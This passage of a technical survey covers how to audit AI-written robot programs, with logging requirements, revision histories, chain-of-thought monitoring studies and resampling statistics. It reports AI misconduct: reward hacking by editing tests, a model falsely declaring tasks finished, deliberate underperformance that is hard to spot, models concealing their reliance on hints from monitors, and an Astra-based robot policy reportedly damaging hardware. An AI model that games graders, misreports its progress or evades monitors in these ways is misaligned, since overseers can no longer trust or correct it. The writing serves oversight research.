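Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MobiAgent*, describe a related design that has no program at all. A planner outputs the name of a skill $s_k$ and a short instruction $\ell_k$, such as "pick the red can", and a network trained for that skill produces the next $L$ movements from the instruction and the current observation $o_t$:

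$$a_{t:t+L} = \Pi^{(s_k)}(\ell_k, o_t).$$

The camera image affects the movement directly here, as in any VLA. The same happens within a single line of a program when that line calls a learned skill. A log that records only the skill's name, such as "pick", also doesn't show which version of the network moved the arm. MobiAgent's developers kept retraining its skills on recordings of earlier attempts, and success on a simulated benchmark rose from 18.75% after the first round to 27.5% after the third.

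CaPtain itself takes the opposite approach, training a 4-billion-parameter model to write code using 22 low-level primitives, with no grasp or place skills. The model must specify each gripper position and when to close the gripper. The system appends a receipt to the output of each robot call. For a movement, the receipt records why the motion stopped, the distance covered, the peak force and the gripper's opening before and after. For a detection, it records the object's identity, position and offset from the destination.

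These receipts matter because a command may end early. CaPtain's `move_to` stops at the first contact unless the program sets a mode that tolerates force. A line that tells the arm to move 20 cm may therefore move it only 6 cm before it hits a cupboard door. The receipt shows whether the arm completed the move or stopped early, and the model can use that information in its next program.

A receipt can repeat a measurement error. If the detector mistakes tomato sauce for soup, the receipt will probably record soup at the position of the tomato sauce. The model can also misjudge receipts. A `finish()` call shows that the model treated the task as complete, but the task may be unfinished. In standard simulated tests, Fan and colleagues found that the model called `finish()` on an unfinished task in 7.1% of episodes before reinforcement learning and 2.1% afterwards.

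### Programs that change during the task

When a coding agent revises its program during a task, the record of the run is the sequence of programs and any input the model received between them.

In the CaP-X tiers that allow revision, the agent receives each program's printed output and error messages before it writes the next. Some tiers add a camera image, or another model's description of what has changed in the scene. The descriptions improved success, while sending the images directly reduced it. The scene never resets during a trial, so each program starts from the state the previous one left. The final program could behave quite differently if run alone from the original scene.

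The information an agent receives between programs can also explain details in the code that otherwise look arbitrary. In one trial, an agent had to restack two cubes. Its first program requested a grasp for the red cube and got a point about 0.11 m from the base of the robot, although the cube was about 0.70 m away. The next program added a rule to use the cube's position instead if the grasp point was less than 0.2 m from the base. An investigator with only the second program would find the 0.2 unexplained. The agent's comment mentions the bad grasp point, and the output from the first run can confirm that the robot received it.

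A person may also supply the missing information. When a robot failed to pick up an apple, its user typed "grasped the apple too high". CaP-Agent0 then changed the code and succeeded on the second attempt. Neither the first program nor the robot's sensors would have supplied that explanation.

In standard tests, CaPtain's trained model made an average of 32.6 requests per episode, each with its own code or a decision to stop. Many requests were only for looking at the scene or checking a result. As the history approaches the model's context limit, the system replaces older turns with a short list of the commands they ran and keeps only the 12 most recent images. To reconstruct a run, an investigator would need the full history and a record of which parts were still in the model's context when it wrote each program.

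### When the program that runs differs from the draft

Even a complete set of model outputs may not show which code ran. In its strongest configuration, CaP-Agent0 gets nine candidate responses from three models before each turn. Another model call combines them into one program, and only that program runs. Someone who found a candidate in a log could easily mistake it for the program that ran.

In the system Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built in *RegHarness*, a coder drafts code one step at a time, and an auditor accepts, rewrites or rejects each draft before the robot runs it. If the auditor rewrites a draft, the robot runs the new version. The same language model fills both roles, and Liu and colleagues note that the auditor's changes can therefore introduce errors of their own.

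After each test, a verifier judges whether the step succeeded and the auditor recommends what to do next. Under fixed rules, the system keeps the step only if the code ran without error, the verifier passed it and the auditor recommended keeping it. To test the next draft, the system resets the simulated scene and reruns all the kept steps.

The history of a run is longer than its final program when the robot starts again from step 1 each time a step is added or redrafted. Suppose a plan has three steps and the second needs two attempts. The robot runs step 1, then steps 1 and 2, then step 1 with a new draft of step 2, and finally all three steps. It has executed eight steps, but the final program contains only three.

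Rerunning the kept steps doesn't reproduce the earlier run exactly. The system reuses the grasp it sampled the first time, but doesn't check the new run against the old one. In two of the benchmark's tasks, a cabinet settles differently after each reset. The method also needs a scene that software can reset, so Liu and colleagues use it only in simulation. In a real kitchen, a failed attempt may leave a cup on the floor, and a software reset can't put it back.

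The checks can pass a plan that does the wrong thing. One task involved tomato sauce, but the robot found no object by that name and used a bottle instead. The system kept all eight steps of the plan because it judged each step against its own goal. The auditor traced the problem to the choice of object only after the finished plan failed the benchmark's final test. Without that result, a log of eight passed steps would have been misleading. The next plan used the can.

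RegHarness also shows how much of a robot's behaviour can come from code below the program. Liu and colleagues compared it with RATs, an earlier agent that writes complete programs, using the same model and the same 180 simulated trials throughout. RATs succeeded 71 times with its original library of skills and 135 times with an improved library. Adding the step-by-step checks to the original library raised the total from 71 to 105, and making both changes raised it to 158. Between runs, a coding agent had revised the skills and other code, and the researchers could switch each revision on or off. A record of the robot programs without the library or the switch settings would leave out what mattered most to these results.

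### Programs that stay frozen

Freezing a program avoids the problem of revision during a run. In *ACE-CaP-0*, a coding agent developed programs for eight real-world tasks, including inserting a charger and passing a shoe from one arm to the other. During development, people reset the scene up to ten times per task, and the agent could request demonstrations or run simulations. The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times with no person or coding agent involved. One text therefore covers all 30 trials of a task, and an inspector can read it before the first trial.

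In 19 of the 240 trials, a program that had worked on other attempts failed even though its text had not changed. Freezing the program makes its commands easier to account for, but the camera readings and the charger's position can still vary between trials.

The agent refined another program from the same project through ten rounds of simulation before anyone tried it on the robot. There, it failed to insert the charger in all 30 trials because it couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than the real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind regions at close range. The researchers consider the failure consistent with this mismatch, although they didn't isolate it as the cause. Someone who read only the code couldn't have known that its assumptions about depth readings were wrong.

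An auditor can partly check that a frozen program runs without its language model. *RHO* (2026) tested programs in the S4 tier of CaP-X and reported success in 490 of 700 trials. An audit of the source code found no imports of the usual software for contacting language models, and a separate file recorded the test protocol. But the S4 primitives include Molmo, a vision-language model that points to objects in images. Searching a program's imports can't rule out a model inside a primitive, so an auditor has to check the primitives too.

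### Storing enough to reconstruct a run

An investigator who wants to know what happened in a particular run needs the program and several other records.

| What to store | What the investigator could otherwise get wrong |
|---|---|
| Every program that ran, in order, with drafts kept separately | Which text controlled the robot at a given moment |
| Versions of all libraries and networks, with their settings | What a call such as `pick_obj` did on that day |
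| Every value a primitive returned, including random choices such as a sampled grasp | Which branch the program took, and why |
| The camera images and depth readings behind those values | Whether the detector was right |
| Receipts with stopping reasons, forces and gripper openings | Whether the arm carried out its commands |
| Everything the model saw between programs, including messages from people | What new information came before a revision |
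| The starting scene, any resets and the final result | Whether a program began from a changed scene, and whether the task succeeded |

If the program is frozen, the investigator can skip the row about revisions. The other rows still apply, although storing every camera image may be expensive, and the images will show the people in the kitchen as well as the cups. A system could keep only the images from moments when the program made a decision, but it would lose evidence of any collision that happened between decisions.

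Without moving the robot, an engineer can test whether the command record is complete. They rerun the stored programs and replace each primitive with a stand-in that returns the logged value. The programs should make the same calls in the same order. If they don't, the record is missing something, such as a random number or a setting that someone changed. In the hidden-person case, this replay would reproduce the 3.1 m reading and the `pick_obj` call that followed. The stored camera image would show the hand beside the cup.

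## Monitoring studies on whether code reveals why it was written

With full records, an investigator can replay the cup program and confirm that a reading of 0.3 m kept one cup on the table, but the replay doesn't explain why the model wrote a 0.5 m rule. To find out which records help answer that question, researchers have compared different monitors, which are people or models that read an AI system's outputs to detect misbehaviour. Some monitors read only the system's actions or code, while others also read its chain of thought.

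### One rule, several motives

The rule's six lines could have come from caution around people, a copied example, or the model's training. If its developers used an automatic grader, the model may have learned that programs with a check for people tend to score well.

Bayes' rule gives the amount that a reader can learn about two motives, $m_1$ and $m_2$, from a program $P$:

$$\frac{\Pr(m_1 \mid P)}{\Pr(m_2 \mid P)} = \frac{\Pr(P \mid m_1)}{\Pr(P \mid m_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(m_1)}{\Pr(m_2)}.$$

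The left-hand side is the odds between the two motives after someone reads the program, and the last fraction is the odds before. The middle fraction compares how likely each motive was to produce this exact program. If both motives were equally likely to produce it, that fraction equals 1 and reading the code doesn't change the odds.

Suppose an example in the prompt uses a threshold of 0.5 m. A model that copies from it might write 0.5 nine times out of ten, while a cautious model might choose 0.5 three times out of ten. Finding 0.5 in the program is then evidence for copying, by a ratio of three to one. But the investigator needs the prompt and some knowledge of how the model behaves to work this out, and the program's six lines contain neither.

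The motive matters because a model that added the rule for a grader's benefit might leave it out of the next program when it expects no grading.

### Misbehaviour that shows in the code

Some shortcuts are visible in the code itself. Reward hacking means earning a high score from a grader without doing the intended task, for example by deleting a test that the program fails. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to solve programming-contest problems. The model could edit both its solution and the test file in one setting, but only its solution in the other.

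GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts after reading the tests, the final files and the results of running them. It checked for altered tests, hard-coded answers, special treatment of known inputs and other ways around the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same shortcut label in 95.9% of the 107,035 attempts it checked, and a blind human audit of 305 attempts, assisted by a language model, matched the labels in 97.0%. So different readers of the same files can largely agree on whether they contain a shortcut. On the held-out problems with editable tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved changes to the tests, which anyone can find by comparing the old file with the new one.

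Jiang and colleagues also built a detector that scored a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time, averaged over problems. Because it used the network's internal states as well as features of the finished files, this figure doesn't show how well a reader could detect shortcuts from the code alone.

The labels describe what the model did but not why. A model might hard-code an answer to fool the grader, or because it misread the problem and thought it had to handle only the examples. The distinction may not matter much for discouraging shortcuts in training, but it matters a good deal when deciding whether to trust the model with a robot.

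A formal account by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, helps explain why code can be enough in one case and not in the other. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property that the monitor is looking for. They assume that $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output, as it does when the question is whether code bypasses its tests. It follows that

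$$I(Y; Z \mid X, O) = 0.$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here it is zero because a perfect reader who already has the prompt and the code can learn nothing more about $Y$ from the reasoning. This assumption doesn't hold for motives. Different motives can lie behind the same prompt and code, so the reasoning may contain information about the motive that the code lacks.

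Anwar and colleagues also point out that a chain of thought can share information with the output even if the model wrote it to fit an answer it had already chosen. And real monitors are imperfect and may miss a shortcut in the code that the reasoning would have revealed.

### Monitors that also read the reasoning

Baker and colleagues (2025) studied monitors for reward hacking in coding tasks. Anwar and colleagues based one of their experiments on that work. They show a model two tests that its program must pass and withhold a third. Code that handles only the two visible cases earns full reward but can fail the hidden test.

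*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites Baker and colleagues to support the view that monitors can catch more misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought than by reading actions alone. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward often say so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", but a program that special-cases two inputs seldom includes such an admission.

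Guan and colleagues (2025) assembled a broader set of tests, which OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types of task. In the first, experimenters change the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor has to work out which steps the model took to solve a problem that has few valid solutions. In the third, the monitor has to determine a measurable property of the output, such as whether a coding agent tried to hack its reward.

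The monitor was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran it with three sets of records:

| Monitor | What it could read |
|---|---|
| Action-only | Inputs, final outputs, tool calls and their results |
| Chain-of-thought-only | Inputs and chain of thought |
| Full-context | All of these |

An inspector with the user's request, the robot program and its logged readings is in much the same position as the action-only monitor.

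OpenAI summarised each monitor's performance in one score, called g-mean². The name denotes the square of a geometric mean, which for two rates is simply their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate}).$$

A monitor that detects 80% of cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything detects every case but scores zero, because it also raises false alarms on all the rest.

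Monitors that read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, scored substantially higher than the monitor that saw only actions. Scores also generally rose as the reasoning got longer. This supports the claim that reasoning contains useful evidence missing from actions. The evidence is limited because one OpenAI model judged others, and some apparent misses were cases where the monitor disagreed with the grader that supplied the correct answers.

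OpenAI reports that a monitor can often flag highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. It gives deliberately poor performance in a safety evaluation as a harder case, because poor work looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or chose not to. The same problem arises with the Encore robot program that skipped the bottom drawer, since its code would be identical if the coding agent had never wanted to open the drawer.

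These studies used software and question-answering tasks. None compared a monitor given only a robot program with one given the same program and the model's reasoning, so whether the advantage carries over to robot code is untested.

### A monitor for a robot's reasoning

In the closest robot study, *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) monitored VLAs that write reasoning before they move. They trained a separate network, TRUST, to read the camera images and the reasoning as the VLA writes it. TRUST estimates the chance that the finished reasoning will be correct, and flags the reasoning when that chance falls below a threshold. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, provided the reference judgments, counting reasoning as correct if its claims about the scene were true and the behaviour it proposed was suitable.

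Of 730 pieces of reasoning from a driving model, TRUST flagged 86.4% of the incorrect ones and 10.3% of the correct ones. About a quarter of the pieces were incorrect, so these rates work out to roughly 152 true alarms and 57 false ones.

TRUST can also steer the VLA towards words that it predicts will lead to correct reasoning. This raised the driving model's share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. In simulated drives that the unsteered model had handled badly, collisions fell by 30.4%. For a model that controls a robot arm, steering raised the accuracy of claims about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success hardly changed. In one case, the arm's model wrote that it was holding the cream cheese when it wasn't, and correcting the text barely changed the arm's next movements.

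Karnik and colleagues measured whether the arm's reasoning was true of the scene, not whether it was the model's real reason for acting. A monitor could thus be very good at finding errors in that reasoning even if the reasoning has little to do with how the arm moves. Similarly, a monitor checking a robot program could approve a sensible explanation of the 0.5 m rule that had no part in producing the rule.

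### Why the reasoning may become less informative

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. The first is that a model has to write out some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so any sufficiently long series of steps has to go through the written text, which acts as working memory. The second is that a model may still tend to reason in writing on easier tasks, even though it doesn't have to.

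The cup program is short, and a capable model could probably write it without visible reasoning. An investigator looking for the motive behind the 0.5 m rule would therefore be relying on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Even on a task hard enough to require visible reasoning, the model might write out how to find the cups but not why it chose 0.5 m.

Korbak and colleagues warn that changes in training could weaken both reasons. A model rewarded only for results may drift away from readable English. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the reasoning may reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. New architectures might let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers, without writing it down.

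OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI attributes most of the decline under ordinary conditions to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, but it remained on some tasks. Astra could also do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in writing, a condition in which a monitor can examine only the model's actions.

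The action-only monitor, however, scored higher on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of health questions, Astra's final answers more often than its chain of thought acknowledged the change experimenters had made to influence them. The chain of thought tended to give what looked like an independent rationale. Chain of thought therefore isn't always more revealing than the final answer, even though it gave monitors more evidence on average.

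OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's behaviour can improve while the model becomes harder to monitor, or the reverse.

Some observers suspected that Astra's architecture explained its increased control over its own chain of thought. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before each written token. After the reports, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy this design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the increased control.

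In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave small looped models the correct answer, presented as a user's guess, and had a monitor judge whether the models' reasoning revealed that they had relied on it. When the prompt told a 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal this, doubling its loops from four to eight cut its monitorability score on logic problems from 77.9% to 41.8%, but scores on some other tasks changed little. Looped models weren't systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

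Chain-of-thought monitoring can also fail in models with existing architectures. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that a method called TRACE consistently detected reward hacking better than a chain-of-thought monitor in mathematics tasks with a loophole. TRACE cuts the model's reasoning short, makes it answer immediately, and measures how much reward the answer earns.

An investigator may not have the raw reasoning, because developers may show users a summary instead. The reader then has to trust both that the summary reflects the reasoning and that the reasoning reflects the decision. Outside evaluators can also lack access. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, used GPT-5.5 for some comparisons because it couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing raw reasoning to users, because making it public could push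 developers to train the reasoning to look safe. A robot program is easier to obtain, because the computer that runs it must have a copy.

Astra's decline is relevant to robots as well as software. *Inspect Robots* (2026) cites a report that a robot policy based on Astra took several unsafe actions and damaged hardware. *Inspect Robots* also describes guards that block dangerous commands, such as a limit on how far a robot can move in one action. These guards work the same way whatever the model's reasons.

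### Reasons written beside the code

A model can also put its reasons in the program, in a comment such as `# keep clear of people` or a name such as `SAFE_DISTANCE`. Python ignores the comment. It uses the name to look up a value, but renaming `SAFE_DISTANCE` to `GRADER_BONUS` throughout the file would not change how the arm moves. The number 0.5 and the `<` sign are guaranteed to be faithful, while the comments and names are ordinary explanation. These words may still affect a later version, because a coding agent can read its own comments before it revises the program.

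Comments often go out of date when someone changes the code beneath them. *LLMCup* (2025) gives the example of a comment that still described a method as loading resource IDs and returning their names after an update had changed what the method did. In the cup program, an engineer might lower the threshold to 0.2 but leave a comment that still gives it as half a metre.

*Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) measured such mismatches with a classifier, which judged 15.05% of human-written comments inconsistent with their code. For comments by six language models, the rate was at most 4%, and for GPT-4-Turbo it was 0.52%. These models were describing existing code, which is easier than keeping comments accurate through many revisions, and the classifier may have made mistakes. The steel-rolling program's "CONSERVATIVE" comment, on a branch that never did anything, shows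 that newer models can still get a description wrong.

The classifier also tested only whether a comment fitted the code. A comment such as "Skip cups within half a metre of a person" can be checked against the next line of code. But "Skip these cups because someone may still be drinking" fits that line whether or not that was why the model wrote it. Running the program doesn't reveal the reason either. *METAMON* (2025) compares documentation with a program's behaviour in automatically generated tests, but a false motive attached to a correct description wouldn't change that behaviour.

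Text next to code can influence what reviewers find. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, 57 of them practitioners and the rest students. Some saw another reviewer's comments before inspecting the code themselves, which helped them find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Those comments pointed to real problems, so the experiment didn't measure how far a reassuring but false comment from the program's own writer would lead an inspector away from one. Reading the program first with its comments removed is a sensible precaution.

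### How much of the reasoning the program needs

If a chain of thought explains a program, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the program. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on 866 Python tasks, 538 of which involved writing new code and the rest fixing bugs. Turning on written reasoning raised the success rate of the model Qwen3-32B from 71.1% to 76.5% on one set of code-writing tasks. On the other set, the rate rose from 68.1% to 69.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. The model could evidently write most of the successful programs without any visible reasoning.

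They then took stored reasoning from four models, cut it short, and gave it to Qwen3-32B along with the original task. Qwen3-32B had to write the program straight away, with its own reasoning turned off. The table shows the percentage of programs that were correct on HumanEval Pro, a set of 164 code-writing tasks.

| Source of the reasoning | All of it | First half | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
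| Qwen3-32B | 76.8 | 74.2 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 76.2 | 72.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7 | 79.1 | 76.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 77.4 | 75.8 | 74.0 |

None of these drops was statistically significant after a correction for the study's 180 tests, but leaving out the second half of the reasoning may still cause a small real loss. Across the two sets of code-writing tasks, success fell in seven of eight comparisons when Qwen3-32B received only the first half.

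For an investigator, the larger problem is that Huang and colleagues tested whether the new program was correct, and many different programs can be correct. Suppose the test for the cup program is whether it clears an empty kitchen. The program would pass with a threshold of 0.5 m, 0.2 m or none at all. The model might choose the threshold, the one number that matters to the person at the table, in the half of the reasoning that the experimenters removed, and the success rate would be the same.

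One example from Huang and colleagues suggests a close connection between reasoning and code. Qwen3-32B produced 7,430 tokens of reasoning before writing a 12-line program, and the complete function appeared in that reasoning 211 tokens before the end. Such reasoning is partly a record of drafting, and an investigator could use it to see when a threshold first appeared and which alternatives the model considered. In a sample that Huang and colleagues labelled by hand, 43.0% of the reasoning passages written for new code were about choosing an approach and 34.3% were about checking one. They caution that a passage that appears to check a solution doesn't show that the model checked it internally.

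A stronger test would replace 0.5 with 0.2 in the stored reasoning and see whether the model's program changed to match. Without such a test, the raw reasoning and the prompt are better evidence than the code about why the rule exists, though neither is conclusive. The program and its readings are better evidence about why the cup stayed on the table. If the reasoning settled on 0.3 m but the program contains 0.5, the robot used 0.5, and the investigator has good reason to doubt that the reasoning fully explains the rule.

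## Resampling studies on what the model would write for other inputs

A reader can work out from the cup program what the robot would do if a cup were at a different distance from a person, but not whether the model would have kept the 0.5 m rule if the user had said "quickly", or whether it would write the rule again if given the same request.

### Two kinds of "what if"

These are counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. The question about distance changes the readings and keeps the program. With $s'$ for the changed readings, the robot's next command would be

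$$a'_t = \mathrm{Exec}(P, L, s'_{1:t}).$$

An engineer has the program $P$ and the libraries $L$ on file and chooses the readings, so they can calculate the answer.

The question about the request changes what the model reads, and the model then writes a new program:

$$P' \sim M(\cdot \mid r', c).$$

Here $r'$ is the changed request and $c$ is the rest of the prompt, including any description of the scene. The symbol $\sim$ means that $P'$ is drawn at random from the programs the model $M$ might write. The old program doesn't appear in this expression, and $M$ can write a different program even if the request stays the same.

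One program is also weak evidence about the other programs a model might write. If one model includes the 0.5 m rule every time and another includes it half the time, finding the rule in the cup program favours the first model by only two to one.

When a neural network controls the robot directly, researchers have no readable rule to calculate from, so they have to estimate even the effect of other readings. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to imitate a simulated agent and had a language model turn the tree's rules into an explanation. People predicted the agent's next actions more accurately with these explanations, but the tree only approximates the agent.

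### Why the same prompt can give different programs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the system turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

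Suppose the model is about to write the threshold in the cup program. Its score for `0.5` is 2, its score for `0.3` is 1, and every other token is very unlikely to be picked. At a temperature of 1, the system picks `0.5` about 73% of the time. At 0.1, it picks it more than 99.99% of the time. Each chosen token affects the scores of the next, so one early difference can lead to a different program. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives examples ranging from a renamed variable to a different algorithm.

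At temperature 0, the system always takes the token with the highest score. Liang and colleagues used this setting for their robots, and *Beyond Pass@k* describes output at this setting as deterministic. The scores can still vary slightly, which *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes to hardware factors, such as graphics processors running many calculations at once. Computers round decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference that small can change which one the system takes.

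Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, repeatedly asked models to write the same data structure in Python at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the same file in all 50 runs, while Mistral Medium produced 50 different files. All of these files passed their tests. When the task was in Rust, Mistral Medium again wrote 50 different files, but only 31 compiled, so a developer who tried it once could have seen it either succeed or fail.

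### How robot code changes with the request

*RoboInspector* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models that wrote code for simulated robot arms. One task was to put rubbish in a bin. The shortest request was like "throw the rubbish". A second included the purpose, as in "drop the rubbish into the bin", and a third also gave the limits of the robot's workspace. Each model had 50 trials per request, at a temperature of 0.1 and with the objects in random positions.

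One fault the researchers counted was steps in the wrong order, such as opening the gripper before moving to the bin. GPT-4o's code had this fault in 12 of 50 trials with the shortest request, but in only 2 of 50 when the request named the purpose. The totals below combine the counts for all eight models, and each is out of 400 trials. The second task was to take out a light bulb.

| What the request included | Wrong order, rubbish task | Wrong order, light-bulb task |
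|---|---|---|
| Object and action | 90 | 84 |
| Object, action and purpose | 24 | 17 |
| Object, action, purpose and a condition | 24 | 35 |

Naming the purpose helped a great deal in both tasks. Adding a condition didn't change the total for the rubbish task but doubled it for the light bulb task, so a more detailed request isn't always safer.

The 12 faulty trials also show why reading one program isn't enough. GPT-4o received the same request in the other 38 trials and didn't make this mistake, so an inspector who had read one of those programs would have had no warning of it. The objects were in different places each time, though, so random token sampling may not explain all the variation. The three requests also contained different information, so the study can't isolate the effect of simple rewording.

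More recent models still have trouble with vague requests. *Auto-HSI* (2026) used three of them, including DeepSeek v4 Pro, to write code for groups of robots, and compared where each program sent the robots with the positions given by a reference program. The behaviour was similar enough to count as a success in 91.4% of 270 trials, but in only 68.75% of those where the robots had to form a shape and the description gave a medium or low level of detail.

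The closest evidence on the effect of rewording alone comes from ordinary software. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025) added typos, synonyms and paraphrases to prompts for four models at temperature 0. They compared the structure of the resulting programs on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). On 22 open-ended tasks that they wrote themselves, programs for the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of only about 0.7, and similarity dropped below 0.5 once they altered 10% of the prompt. Code for well-known programming puzzles was much more stable, probably because the models had seen those puzzles in training. A household request is more like the open-ended tasks, since "put the cups in the sink" leaves most of the program unspecified.

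But Paleyes and colleagues measured the structure of the code, which can be a poor guide to the robot's behaviour. Changing 0.5 to 0.2 in the cup program would barely affect its similarity score, but the robot would take the cup from beside the person's hand. Writing the same loop in a different style could lower the score a lot without changing any movement.

### Counting a rule across many programs

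An inspector can estimate what the model would write for other inputs by collecting requests like those the robot will receive, having the model write a program for each, and counting how many programs have the property they care about. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of security faults in generated code, took three programs per task from each model because a single one might not be typical of the model's output.

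An inspector can look for the rule about people by running each program with stand-in primitives that report a cup 0.3 m from a person, and recording whether the program calls `pick_obj`. A solver could extend the check to every distance. Running the programs is better than searching them for `0.5`, because one program might use `>=` and put `pick_obj` inside the condition, while another might move the test to a separate function. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a related method that runs all the candidate programs and groups them by behaviour, although its purpose is to choose one of them. Readable code is an advantage here because the inspector can establish exactly what each sampled program does at 0.3 m, though they remain uncertain about the programs they didn't sample.

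Suppose the inspector samples 60 programs for 60 different requests, and all of them contain the rule. Let $q$ be the rate at which the model leaves it out. The chance of seeing no omissions in 60 independent programs is $(1-q)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-q)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

The true rate could therefore be nearly 5%. If it were any higher, a sample of 60 would contain at least one omission more than 95% of the time. A company whose robots received 1,000 such requests a day might run almost 50 programs a day without the rule. To lower this 95% upper bound to 1%, the inspector would need about 300 programs with no omissions, or about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. If one of the original 60 programs lacked the rule, the bound would rise to about 7.7%.

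The calculation applies only to requests like those in the sample. If all 60 came from engineers in an empty laboratory, the result is weak evidence about a hurried request in a crowded kitchen. The calculation also assumes that the programs are independent. Suppose the inspector used only six requests and generated ten programs for each, but the model always gave the same result for the same request. The inspector would have six independent observations instead of 60, and the upper bound would be about 39%. A model may also behave differently when a request contains a rare cue that the sample lacks.

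A model needs to be sampled again after it is updated. Jacopin gave several versions of Claude Opus a Rust task with tests to include in the file. Three successive versions left out all the tests, in one run each. The next version, Opus 4.6, included every test in all ten of its runs.

### Changing the prompt to find what a rule depends on

Sampling can also help explain why the model wrote the 0.5 m rule. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

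In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated it. When the system renamed the parameters `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, only 1 of 30 responses had the error, so the original names were evidently the main cause.

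An investigator could do the same with the cup program by removing the prompt example that uses 0.5 m and generating 30 new programs. If the new programs still check for people but use other thresholds, the example probably supplied the number but not the idea of checking. If the check disappears as well, the model probably took the whole rule from the example. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at roughly one to two dollars. They present their explanations as claims about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. The person at the table may only need to know which changes to the prompt would remove the rule.

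### Whether chain of thought predicts other answers

A chain of thought could in principle be more useful here than code. If the model's reasoning is "someone may still be using this cup", a reader might expect the same care with plates, or when the model is asked to hurry. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers to new questions, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation passes the test if the model does say so, even though penguins can't fly.

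The researchers measured precision, the share of new questions on which the model's answer matches what people infer from its explanation, counting only questions for which the explanation implied an answer. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's precision was 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained itself afterwards. In one example, it wrote that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find there.

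Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations, so readers can't identify the useful ones by how convincing they seem. Reasoning written before the answer had no clear advantage over explanations written after it, although only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the answer.

Newer models give somewhat better grounds for optimism. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Other models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. If $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions, the researchers' measure is

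$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

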